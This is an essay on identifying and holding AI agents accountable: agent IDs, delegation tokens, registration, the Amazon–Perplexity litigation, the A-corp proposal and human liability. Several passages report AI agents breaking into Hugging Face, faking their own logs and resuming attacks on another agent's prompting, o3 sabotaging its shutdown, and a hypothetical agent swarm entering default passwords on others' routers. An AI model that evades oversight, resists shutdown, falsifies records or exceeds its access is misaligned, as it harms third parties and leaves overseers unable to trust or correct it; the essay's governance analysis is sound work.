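An ID shows which agent is requesting something, but not whether anyone has authorized the request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses authorization. When an agent books a flight, a budget written only into its prompt is not a secure limit, so the paper proposes letting the agent buy only through a booking service that stores the user's credit card securely and enforces a spending limit.

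Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. It uses three tokens, which are small digital files that a website can verify:

- the user's ID token, which is the same as in an ordinary login
- the agent's ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits
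- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two, states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and can include a way to revoke it

The hard part is stating what the agent may do. Plain language is convenient but ambiguous, so an agent may misread a phrase like "sensitive data". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal permissions, which the user then reviews. These permissions would mainly cover resources, such as folders, websites and accounts, because ordinary software can reliably block access to a folder but can't judge whether a report is sensible. In the hotel example, "order only from these five suppliers" could become a formal permission, but "don't overpay" would have to stay in the prompt.

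A delegation token can also give a service information about an agent's limits. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal sends it a specialist's video, which it can't process, so the agent suggests a diagnosis without using the video. If the agent had used a token that listed this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

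### From an order to an investigation

Suppose the vendor and the towel supplier have adopted both proposals. The hotel manager signs a delegation that lets the purchasing agent spend up to €6,000 on towels before March 1. The agent starts its ordering subagent, and the vendor gives the subagent an ID that links to the purchasing agent. The subagent orders 400 towels at €14 each, or €5,600 in total, and presents its ID and the delegation. The supplier's software checks the vendor's signature, that the ID matches the message, and that the order is within the delegation's limits. It then accepts the order and stores the ID with it.

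The confirmation never arrives, so the subagent tries again, and the supplier accepts a second order. The hotel now owes €11,200 for 800 towels. If the delegation limits each order to €6,000, both orders are valid. If it limits the total, the supplier's software could add up the hotel's orders and reject the second one. But if the subagent had tried a second supplier instead, neither supplier would have known about the other's order. Only a party that sees both payments, such as the hotel's bank or the vendor's payment tool, can enforce a limit on the total.

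When the hotel complains, the supplier finds that the same instance placed both orders 40 seconds apart, which suggests a mistake. The supplier sends the ID to the vendor, which opens that instance's log, finds the missing confirmation and checks whether instances at the other 199 hotels have made the same mistake. The vendor can then fix the fault and add the incident to the product's record. If a different subagent had placed the second order, both IDs would lead to the same parent.

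The ID helps the vendor here more than it helps the hotel. The supplier already knew its customer from the hotel's account, and could have found two identical orders without an ID. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that in their example of scam phone calls, IDs might only save investigators time. IDs help more when an agent uses many services. An account or access key usually works at only one service, so ten suppliers with complaints about a faulty agent might not realize it was the same agent. The ID also doesn't settle who pays for the extra towels, which depends on the contracts.

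### Reasons to carry an ID

A vendor gains little by being the first to issue IDs, because they are useless until other companies can read them. Chan and colleagues expect services and governments to create the pressure to adopt them. A website could slow down requests from agents without an ID, or offer its best connections only to agents that have one. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs when agents make large transactions. The precedent is HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, which became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it.

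*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes agent channels, which are separate entrances that a service builds for agents. A channel could attract agents by being faster or having fewer limits than the website for people. If a harmful program began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close the channel without shutting out human customers. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect channels to be easier to establish while agents still have trouble with websites designed for people. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so establishing channels is urgent.

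Neither paper recommends IDs in every case. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. Under its proposal, agents without IDs could still use services.

### What others can learn about agents

An agent's ID is of little use without records linked to it, so *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats identifiers as one of three measures, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, and does not require storing the data afterward. With IDs, it could also reveal patterns across agents, such as several raising prices together. Logs are better for harm that emerges slowly. For example, bias in a hiring agent may become visible only when someone compares its decisions over several years. The paper proposes collecting more data where the risk is higher.

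*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that visibility into agents helps regulators spot problems and judge whether their remedies work, and that consumers are unlikely to trust agents with important tasks without it. Developers can design agents to record their activity automatically, which in one respect makes them easier to monitor than human employees. But agents act too fast and in too many places for traditional supervision.

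Developers disclose little about their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only four had an agent-specific system card. The developers of 25 published no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information on testing by outsiders. For most of these agents, an ID would therefore have had no agent-specific system card to link to. The survey covers agents as of around the end of 2025, so developers may disclose more about newer ones.

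### Disclosure, identity, authority and registration

Debates about identifying agents often mix up four measures with different purposes.

| Measure | What it establishes | In the towel order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | That a person is dealing with an AI | The supplier's salesperson knows that software wrote the email |
| Agent ID | Which instance is acting, and who runs it | The supplier can trace both orders to one subagent |
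| Delegation | Whose permission the agent has, and for what | The supplier sees that the hotel allows purchases up to €6,000 |
| Registration | That a public body has a product or company on its list | No entry, because buying towels is not a high-risk use |

An agent can satisfy any of these without the others. An email that ends "written by an AI assistant" does not show which of the 200 hotels sent it. An agent with a genuine ID may order a €60,000 boiler that nobody approved. A thief may use a stolen delegation token that carries valid permission to buy towels. The EU Act's transparency rules require only disclosure to people, so a vendor does not have to notify a supplier's website or sales agent.

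The EU's registration duty covers high-risk systems. Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and its system before selling the system for most of the uses listed in Annex III. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database, which is mostly public, although entries on areas such as policing and migration are in a restricted section. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead.

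The recruitment agent's vendor would therefore register the product once, regardless of how many employers bought it or how many instances they ran. The supermarket chain, as a private company, would not have to register its use. The cashier could look up the product's purpose and provider, but the entry would not mention the Saturday shift or the note. New York's disclosure statements are even less specific, because they list developers rather than products. China requires many public generative AI services to file with its internet regulator, but those filings also describe services, not individual instances.

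The EU, California and New York laws do not require anyone to register individual agent instances, and it is hard to see what a public register of them would achieve. The 200 hotels alone would create 800 entries in an hour, nearly all for instances that would no longer exist by the time an official looked. It would be more practical to register the companies that issue IDs and require them to keep the records. Regulators could then ask the issuer about a particular instance when they had a reason to.

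Official work on agents has so far focused on guidance and standards. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI, which advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to decide in advance which actions need human approval. In February the US standards institute, NIST, published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorization standards to agents and asked for comments. The EU's code of practice mentions model identification only as an optional safeguard.

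*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that standards bodies have mostly chosen to treat agents like other programs that run in a company's data center. Each program receives a digital certificate, and some designs add a credential that ties it to a human or corporate owner. The survey explains that agents cannot be recognized by their behavior because the same prompt can lead to quite different actions. These standards work well inside one company, which controls every certificate. But a supplier that receives an order from a stranger's agent must also decide which issuers to trust.

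### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

Amazon has gone to court over who may send an agent into its online store. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon alleged that Comet accessed its site without authorization, violating the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's computer crime law (The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* summarizes the claims). In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon accounts, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4.

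The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. On the record before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" in a passage quoted by the law firm ZwillGen.

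The court was facing the question for the first time, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out, and it kept its answer narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the judges expressly declined to create a legal regime for agentic AI and left other claims open, including tort claims. A court might treat an agent that browses from its vendor's servers differently, because the vendor's own computers would then contact the site.

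On September 10, the appeals court rejected Amazon's further request to block Perplexity's assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, since customers agree to its terms of use. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is back in the district court, which does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint as of early December.

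Amazon's parallel dispute with Meta concerns identification more explicitly. Constantin reports that Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, that same weekend after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

Authenticated delegation could settle part of this dispute. Muse could show that a particular customer had authorized a purchase, and would not need that customer's password. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages, and it wants to decide whether agents may shop there at all. An ID would make it easier for Amazon to refuse them. This seriously weakens the argument that companies will adopt IDs voluntarily, which assumes that services will treat identified agents better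 than anonymous ones. If a large shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to make their agents look like ordinary customers. A legal duty to carry an ID would probably need to come with a rule on when a service may refuse an agent that complies.

### Privacy and cost

The most serious objection concerns privacy. An ID that an agent keeps for years works like a tracking cookie. Shops could compare records to learn what the agent's user buys, and advertisers could try to influence that particular agent. *IDs for AI Systems* also warns that a government could force a company to reveal the user behind an ID, and that services might use IDs to rank people and unfairly turn some away.

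A company can reduce these risks by keeping names out of the ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this to internet providers, which know who their customers are but may share that information in a criminal investigation. South and colleagues would give an agent separate credentials for work and private life. The vendor could also issue a new ID for each website, but then the ten suppliers could no longer tell that they were complaining about the same agent unless the vendor connected the complaints. Tracing an agent across services therefore requires some loss of privacy, which matters much less for a hotel buying towels than for a person whose agent books medical appointments.

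Issuing an ID costs little, since computers sign millions of messages a day. Keeping the linked information accurate, storing logs and answering inquiries cost more, and small vendors would be hit hardest. A supplier also can't easily tell an agent's orders from those of an ordinary ordering program, which has no ID, so a rule for agents could end up blocking a program that has worked for fifteen years. Limiting the requirement to large payments would reduce most of these problems, but it would also leave out the small, repeated errors that fifty subagents can produce.

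### Forged and missing IDs

If IDs became common but were easy to forge, a criminal could send spam or attack a website in someone else's name. That person might lack the money or expertise to prove that the ID system had failed. For this reason, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Technical work is making agent IDs harder to forge. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a prototype that checks the operator's identity with biometrics and uses cryptographic proofs to show which program ran. An attacker could not secretly replace the program and keep its ID. But a hidden instruction in a supplier's email can mislead an agent without changing its code, so the agent's proofs would still be valid.

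Certificates in an agent's ID are reliable only if someone checks their claims. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Anyone who certifies agents would need supervision too.

Criminals can also leave out the ID. Services can respond by refusing or slowing down anonymous agents, which could work for banks and telephone networks, since they already check who their customers are. This would do much less against break-ins, because an intruder can avoid the login page where a service asks for an ID. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face's systems by attacking them. Those agents also faked parts of their own logs, so an ID system would have to run outside the agent, in software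 that the model cannot alter.

### Open-weight models and short-lived instances

When people run an agent on their own computers using freely available weights, there may be no company to issue an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an automated service modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates. An OpenClaw user could then get an ID in a few minutes, so a rule requiring IDs would not force everyone to use a large company's agent. The ID would show that the same agent had come back, but somebody would still have to check who ran it and whether its description was true.

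As a partial remedy, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud providers could identify large deployments and ask what they are for, since running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, which businesses usually rent. This would miss a single agent on a home computer, which may be acceptable if the authorities mainly worry about scale. It would also raise the privacy problem again by giving cloud companies more insight into what their customers do.

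Short-lived instances can still be traced. The hotel's ordering subagent may run for ten minutes, but its ID can remain in the supplier's records and the vendor's log for years. The links between parents and subagents are less reliable. A user can copy the text of one session into another, and the new instance will have no recorded connection to the old one. If the hotel's own software combines agents from two companies, neither company may know about the combination. A supplier could ask for one ID that covers the whole order, but the hotel or whoever built the combination would have to provide it.

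### Evidence before rules

In *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI argues that it is too early for new rules because policymakers do not yet know enough about how people will use agents or what the effects will be. It recommends that governments first gather evidence, including through sandboxes and testbeds, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The report lists 12 main research questions and 45 more detailed ones.

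This is a good argument against a general duty to register agents, because nobody has shown that such a register would prevent or solve anything. It is weaker against small trials of IDs, which would produce the kind of evidence the report says is needed. A regulator could ask several banks and shopping sites to accept agents with IDs for six months, then compare agents with and without IDs on fraud, disputed orders and the time needed to trace a fault. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends much the same approach.

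Part of the case for waiting is also outdated. The report assumed that reliability and security problems were holding back the adoption of agents, which gave governments time to prepare. By 2026, many large companies were scaling up their use of agents, and agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Some evidence can now come only from agents already in use, and regulators will get little of it unless someone is required to keep records. A government could start with a modest rule requiring logs and a named contact for each agent, before deciding what an ID should look like.

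## Whether an agent instance can be a legal unit

A log and a named contact would let an investigator trace an order or a message to a company. Some legal scholars want to go further by imposing duties and penalties on the agents themselves, which requires deciding what counts as one agent. An agent instance has its own task, memory and permissions, and it works well as a unit for keeping records. But courts would have trouble holding it responsible, because it owns nothing and may run for only ten minutes. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a new kind of company to solve this problem.

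### Counting the actors in a home network

Their article opens with an imagined Saturday in 2030. A homeowner accepts the Claude app's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The Claude agent starts 17 copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, an imagined OpenAI model. Cheap agents that run on Qwen, Alibaba's open model, probe the router and nearby access points. Amazon's home assistant, Alexa, coordinates with the group and announces after 20 minutes that the connection can be 60 percent better. The homeowner declines to read the technical details.

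Three months later, the FBI comes to the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defense contractor's, because at least one agent found weaknesses in them and entered default passwords. Claude investigates and finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a service that uses AI to map networks, and that an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the connections. The Qwen instances no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that called itself Claude.

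The number of AI actors in the story depends on whether we count companies, agent instances or shared goals. Five companies are behind the software: Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Amazon and whoever operates MeshBoost. At least 18 instances of Claude took part, along with an unknown number of other agents. If every agent shared the goal of a faster connection, there may have been only one actor.

The article also describes a version in which a stranger tricks a GPT-7 instance into building a network of hijacked devices with the help of 15 Qwen instances, and an innocent Claude instance falls into their trap. Here the GPT-7 and Qwen instances form one actor and the Claude instance another. Sorting the agents by company or by model would not produce this grouping.

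The answer affects who is liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the FBI cites in the story, punishes intentional access without permission, and the homeowner intended only to get faster internet. If a stranger planned the intrusion, prosecutors can charge that person. If the agents made a series of bad decisions on their own, perhaps no person had the required intent, and the contractor would have to sue for something like negligence.

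### Six candidate units

A legal unit must be something that investigators can find, that still exists when a penalty is imposed, and that the penalty can affect. If the penalty is meant to change how an agent behaves, the unit must also match whatever is pursuing the goal. The table applies these tests to six candidates, including a swarm (a group of instances that work together on one task).

| Unit | Can investigators find it? | Does it last? | Can a penalty reach it? | Does it match what pursues the goal? |
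|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if one company hosts them | Usually for years | Only by retraining or withdrawing the model for everyone | No, the same weights can run a buyer and a seller |
| Product | Yes | Until the vendor replaces it | Yes, through a recall or sales ban | No, 200 hotels use it for 200 separate budgets |
| Deployment | Yes, through the customer's accounts | Months or years | Yes, by freezing its accounts and permissions | Often, if it has a single job |
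| Agent instance | Only with good records | Sometimes only minutes | Someone can stop it, but it has no assets | Yes for its own task, but copies may share the goal |
| Swarm | Rarely | Its members keep changing | Only one instance at a time | Sometimes exactly |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when the agent does what the company intends |

Penalizing the weights would be too blunt. If a hotel's purchasing agent cheats a supplier whose sales agent runs on the same model, withdrawing the model punishes the supplier too. Some faults, such as a general tendency to deceive, do come from the weights, but duties on the model's developer already address those.

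A deployment comes closest to passing all four tests. The hotel's deployment has accounts, a budget and usually one purpose, and the hotel or its bank can cut it off in a minute. A deployment stops working as a unit when agents from several deployments cooperate. In the home-network example, Claude, Alexa and MeshBoost each belonged to a different deployment, and no deployment contained the whole operation.

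An agent instance is a useful unit for attributing conduct but a weak one for penalties. In the Hugging Face breach, some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part while others attacked, and only records of each instance can show this. But a penalty on one instance would have achieved little, because another could read the shared message board and continue its work.

It is also unclear when one instance ends and another begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare a long-running agent to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. An agent may receive a new model, then a new prompt, then new memories, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Copying raises a similar problem. A copy may receive only the weights, the weights and the prompt, or the whole conversation so far, and courts would have to choose which copy inherits the original's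 debts.

A company passes every test except the last. OpenAI did not want its agents inside Hugging Face's systems, so a penalty on OpenAI falls on an organization that was not pursuing the agents' goal. How much this matters depends on whether the law needs to influence the agents directly or can leave that to OpenAI.

### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity links an AI's action to the responsible person or company, which is enough if only people and companies face penalties. Agent IDs are one way to provide it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare thin identity to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. They expect resistance, because people whose agents might cause harm are safer if nobody can trace the agent to them. Starting another instance is also much easier than stealing a person's identity.

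Thick identity means telling agents apart as separate actors with lasting, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent that did the harm. The article defends this need by comparing an agent to a Walmart employee who kills someone at work. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the killing or ignored obvious warnings, but in most cases the company could not have known. The employee did know and could have prevented the killing simply by not committing it, so the law needs a way to punish the employee.

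The article argues that an agent is in a similar position. It makes many decisions that no person reviews, and its goals come from a mixture of training, prompts and memories that nobody fully controls.

The comparison between an agent and a Walmart employee leaves out two differences. The state can threaten to take the employee's savings, reputation and freedom, while an agent has nothing to lose until a law gives it something. A vendor can also retrain an agent, change its prompt or take away a tool, but Walmart cannot change its employee's character. The example shows why direct penalties would be useful if they worked on agents.

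Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that penalties would work on AI agents because anything that pursues a goal changes its behavior when the consequences change, much as bacteria swim away from toxins. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. This is reasonable evidence that a model takes a stated penalty into account. To be deterred, a real agent would also have to learn of the penalty, expect someone to enforce it and still be working toward the same goal when the penalty was imposed.

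#### Why penalties must follow goals

The article uses imagined twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the boundaries matter. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins as two people.

If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and will hand Betty her property before a court can seize it. Punishing the right twin no longer helps, and the law must treat the two as one. A Brazilian court faced this confusion in a real case, and ordered two identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test could not show which one was the father.

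Copies of an agent could resemble either version of the twins. The article cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt described them as the only copy, never to be run again.

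Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that some models treat copies as a form of survival. The results could equally reflect sensitivity to dramatic wording, and the experiments did not compare an agent that had many copies with one that had none. A court could not safely rely on such evidence to decide whether 18 Claude instances are one legal unit or eighteen.

### How an A-corp would work

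The proposed solution avoids that decision. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. For the hotel's purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The hotel forms an A-corp and gives it €20,000. A public registry names the people behind it, and a change of ownership takes effect only when someone records it there.
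2. The A-corp receives a secret digital key, which lets its holder act for the company. The hotel gives the key to a purchasing agent, which becomes the manager.
3. The manager issues limited digital certificates to its subagents. One may collect quotes but spend nothing, while another may spend up to €6,000 until March 1. The manager can cancel either certificate at any time.
4. When an order arrives, the supplier's software checks the certificate against the registry, which can also list what each certificate allows. The article estimates that this would take 100 to 300 milliseconds.
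5. An order with a valid certificate counts as the A-corp's own act. If a subagent orders the towels twice within its limits, the A-corp cannot argue that the subagent went beyond its job. The supplier can sue the A-corp and collect from its assets.

The certificates resemble the delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed. The A-corp adds property that belongs to the agents' company and not to the hotel, so a court has something to take. The law would recognize nothing below the A-corp, so the ordering subagent would have no legal existence, and nobody would need to decide whether it was the same agent as yesterday's.

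This provides thin identity because every valid act can be traced to an A-corp and then to its owners. Like shareholders, the owners would normally lose only what they had invested. A court could still hold them personally liable for underfunding the A-corp, mixing its funds with their own, using it for fraud or ordering the harmful act. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib are open to full liability for owners if experience shows that these exceptions are too narrow.

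The article would let businesses adopt the scheme voluntarily at first, since a supplier might prefer customers it can sue. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. The article concludes that the law should eventually require agents that act in public to be registered, and businesses to check their registration. A milder version would apply only to fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. The certificate need not reveal the owner to the business, much as a credit card links a payment to a person whom only the bank can identify.

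### Incentives and selection

Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp owning property. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, including computing power to run at all. If the A-corp owns those resources, a fine makes the goal harder to reach, so a capable manager would avoid acts that lead to fines.

An A-corp would also choose its helpers carefully. In the article's example, one Claude instance is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key and shares it freely, its partner could spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen, and no court would undo the purchase. The Istanbul instance would do better to let its partner book only the car to the airport, and trust it with more later. An A-corp could even use helpers with different goals by letting them spend a little of its money on those goals as wages.

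Some managers will mistakenly give an agent with a competing goal full access to their A-corp. Both agents will then rush to spend its money, and it will soon have none left. The A-corps that survive will be those whose leading agents work toward the same goals. Incentives and selection would thus produce units with coherent goals, without officials having to inspect any model's internals.

#### Whether agents look after their money

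The argument depends on agents protecting their resources, but the best-documented agent running a business did not protect its own. Claudius, which ran Anthropic's office shop, sold goods below cost and gave discounts even though its prompt had warned of bankruptcy. Its supervisor ran on the same model, which should have made their goals easy to align, and was also usually lenient with customers.

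Those models are old by now, and newer agents may well manage their money better. Recent evidence on supervision is less encouraging. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams under a manager agent tested their software less often than single agents did, although every team member ran on the same model. Those teams faced no fines, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that careful management won't appear just because the agents are copies of one another.

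#### What an A-corp can lose

A penalty also has to be large enough to deter. Suppose the hotel's A-corp, with its €20,000, can save €5,000 by skipping a security check, and that skipping it has a 10 percent chance of causing €500,000 in damage. The expected damage is €50,000, so a company that had to pay in full would do the check. The A-corp can lose at most €20,000, so its expected loss is only €2,000. A purely goal-driven manager would skip the check unless the A-corp held more than €50,000.

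Minimum capital or compulsory insurance could fix this, though both would make A-corps more expensive for small businesses. Courts could also make the hotel pay because it gave the A-corp too little money. But then the threat of having to pay would act on the hotel, so deterrence would depend on thin identity, which the A-corp was supposed to improve on.

The agent's incentives also depend on the owner. The article concedes that an owner could withdraw all of the A-corp's money and close it, and an agent that expected to lose its savings anyway would have less reason to protect them. The article expresses the hope that owners of successful A-corps will see the benefit of letting their agents keep some of the money.

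#### How fast selection works

*The Static Agent Assumption* calls the A-corp the most sophisticated legal answer yet to the problem of telling agents apart, but argues that the A-corp depends on agents staying much the same over time. Agents trained to solve long tasks can change how they pursue goals mid-task, so an incentive designed for an agent that plans consistently may fail just when the harmful steps occur. The paper adds that selection removes bad A-corps only after they have done damage, so it penalizes harm without preventing it. It also warns that compulsory registration would be very hard to reform once businesses had built on it.

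The point about speed is the most convincing, because bankruptcy takes months and an agent can send thousands of payments in an hour. The point about agents changing is weaker, since the A-corp is liable whatever state its agents were in.

The critique's alternative, the "Responsibility Ramp", would classify an agent's behavior at each phase of a task, scale liability to how the agent was operating when the harm occurred, and trace the harm to whoever configured the harmful goal. Courts would find these things much harder to establish than who held a key. The critique supports the registry but would have legislators create it separately. That seems sensible, since the registry would help even if agents ignored fines.

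### Objections to the A-corp

*How to Count AIs* argues that its proposal to threaten software with punishment does not require agents to be conscious, afraid or unhappy, only to act as if they were pursuing goals. This answers the objection that the proposal anthropomorphizes software. It remains doubtful whether today's agents pursue goals steadily enough for the proposal to work, and only experiments can settle that.

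A more alarming possibility is that an agent behaves well for years, then turns against people once it has gathered enough power. An A-corp might make this easier by giving the agent a legal way to become rich. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would make those resources visible to courts, which can seize them. An agent with a legal route to its goals would also have more to lose from rebellion, and other A-corps that profit from a stable economy would have reason to help stop it.

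That last reply is weaker if most A-corps run on the same two or three models, because they might share the flaw. The article mentions rules that would require variety in how companies train models, which could reduce this risk.

A related worry is that A-corps would gradually come to control much of the economy. In *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, Davis warns that companies without staff could exploit workers and manipulate prices, but thinks governments have the tools to prevent this. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a handful of AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money and limit the size of those without a good record. These points are reasonable, but governments would have to pass those taxes against the wishes of the A-corps' owners, and one person could own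 thousands of A-corps.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that legal personhood for AI could let people use AI entities as fronts, and that commerce does not need it because electronic agents already conclude trades and contracts for their users. Public ownership records would answer part of the objection. But limited liability would still protect someone who put a risky agent into a thinly funded A-corp, which would be legal.

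#### Agents outside the scheme

Criminals would not register their agents. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues that algorithms running companies would be useful mostly for crime, and has called for bans. Supporters of A-corps answer that unregistered agents would have trouble buying anything, including computing power, if sellers had to check credentials and large markets such as the United States enforced the rule. They say that if a model copied its weights to a secret server, the copy would be like DNA in a test tube, harmless until something ran it.

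The Hugging Face breach weakens this answer. OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers instead of buying access to them. Anyone can also run an agent with public weights at home without buying anything from a seller who checks registration. Registration would make it harder for an agent to build a lasting business outside the law, but would do little to prevent a quick theft. Thick identity would matter most for the agents least likely to be inside an A-corp.

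### Placing every duty on people

A simpler approach gives agents no legal status. In 2015 the Yale law professor Jack Balkin wrote that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when robots cause benefits or injuries. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib quote the passage as an influential version of the view they reject.

Ian Ayres and Balkin applied it to current AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much law depends on what someone intended, and they argue that AI programs have no intentions. They would judge the AI's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that develop or use it responsible. A company should not owe less care because it replaced a human agent with an artificial one. In the home-network story, a court would ask whether a careful technician would have entered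 default passwords on a stranger's router. A careful technician clearly would not have, so whoever was responsible for the agent would have to pay, regardless of intent.

Courts don't need new institutions to hold a company responsible for what its AI agent does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission."

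The main objection to this approach is that penalties on people can't prevent harm that no person could foresee. *How to Count AIs* adds that the responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. But a vendor that must pay for all the harm its agents cause, regardless of fault, can respond without foreseeing the particular mistake. It can sell fewer agents, keep them away from payments, buy insurance or fund research that makes them more reliable. This rule therefore achieves much of what thick identity is meant to achieve. It could also discourage useful agents, because the vendor would bear all the losses while customers enjoyed many of the benefits.

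Maarten Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) also assigns responsibility to the people behind an agent. It argued that there was little reason to recognize agents as "e-persons" because they were still so limited and needed constant human consultation. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib already considered that argument dated when they replied to it, and it no longer applies now that agents can complete a week's work. The case for human responsibility still holds because it depends on who can pay and who can change the agent.

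Deciding how much each party owes is harder. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which so many parties shape an agent that responsibility fragments among them. The homeowner accepted an offer, Anthropic trained a model, and MeshBoost supplied data, and each can plausibly blame another. Joint liability would let the defense contractor collect from any of them, but the contractor would still have to identify them.

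### Duties for agents without rights

The law could also impose duties on agents without making them persons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders, as a decent official would. The paper warns against agents that are completely loyal to their users and will commit any crime on request. Under this proposal, agents would have duties but could not own property, sue or claim any rights.

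Earlier plans for law-abiding software required programmers to translate each rule into code. Current models can read a statute and apply it to a new situation, which makes a general duty to obey the law more practical.

An agent with no property cannot pay a fine, so people would have to enforce its duties. If a tax office wanted to use an agent to select returns for audit, for example, a regulator could first require the developer to show how the agent responds to several hundred unlawful orders, such as an order to audit everyone who donated to an opposition party. Some of the orders would be disguised. The regulator could refuse permission if the agent obeyed too many.

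Once the agent was at work, investigators would be able to tell from its logs whether it had obeyed an unlawful order. They would then ask who had caused the failure. The developer might have trained the agent badly, the tax office might have removed a safeguard, or an official might have tricked the agent. Each could face a penalty, and the regulator could suspend the agent.

In such a case, investigators would judge the agent's act against the duty placed on the agent. They would ask whether the act would have been illegal if a person had done it, a test that California's SB 53 already uses for some crimes. Prosecutors would not need to prove that an official had intended the agent's particular crime.

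The approach also makes it less important to count agents, because every instance has the same duty whether 18 Claudes are one actor or many. This distinction matters only when an illegal act is divided into legal pieces. For example, if a law requires a report for any cash transfer above €10,000, and five instances each send €9,000 to the same person, each may have obeyed the law as far as it could tell. Only someone who saw all five transfers would notice the evasion.

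The summer's break-ins suggest that the idea is partly workable. The agents that refused to attack Hugging Face apparently did so without any legal duty. But one agent that had stopped resumed after another gave it the go-ahead, which shows how easily such restraint can fail. Another problem is that an agent can know the law and still break it because it has the facts wrong. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems after concluding that they were simulated. Developers would therefore have to test how well an agent judges its surroundings as well as its willingness to obey.

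### What legislatures have done

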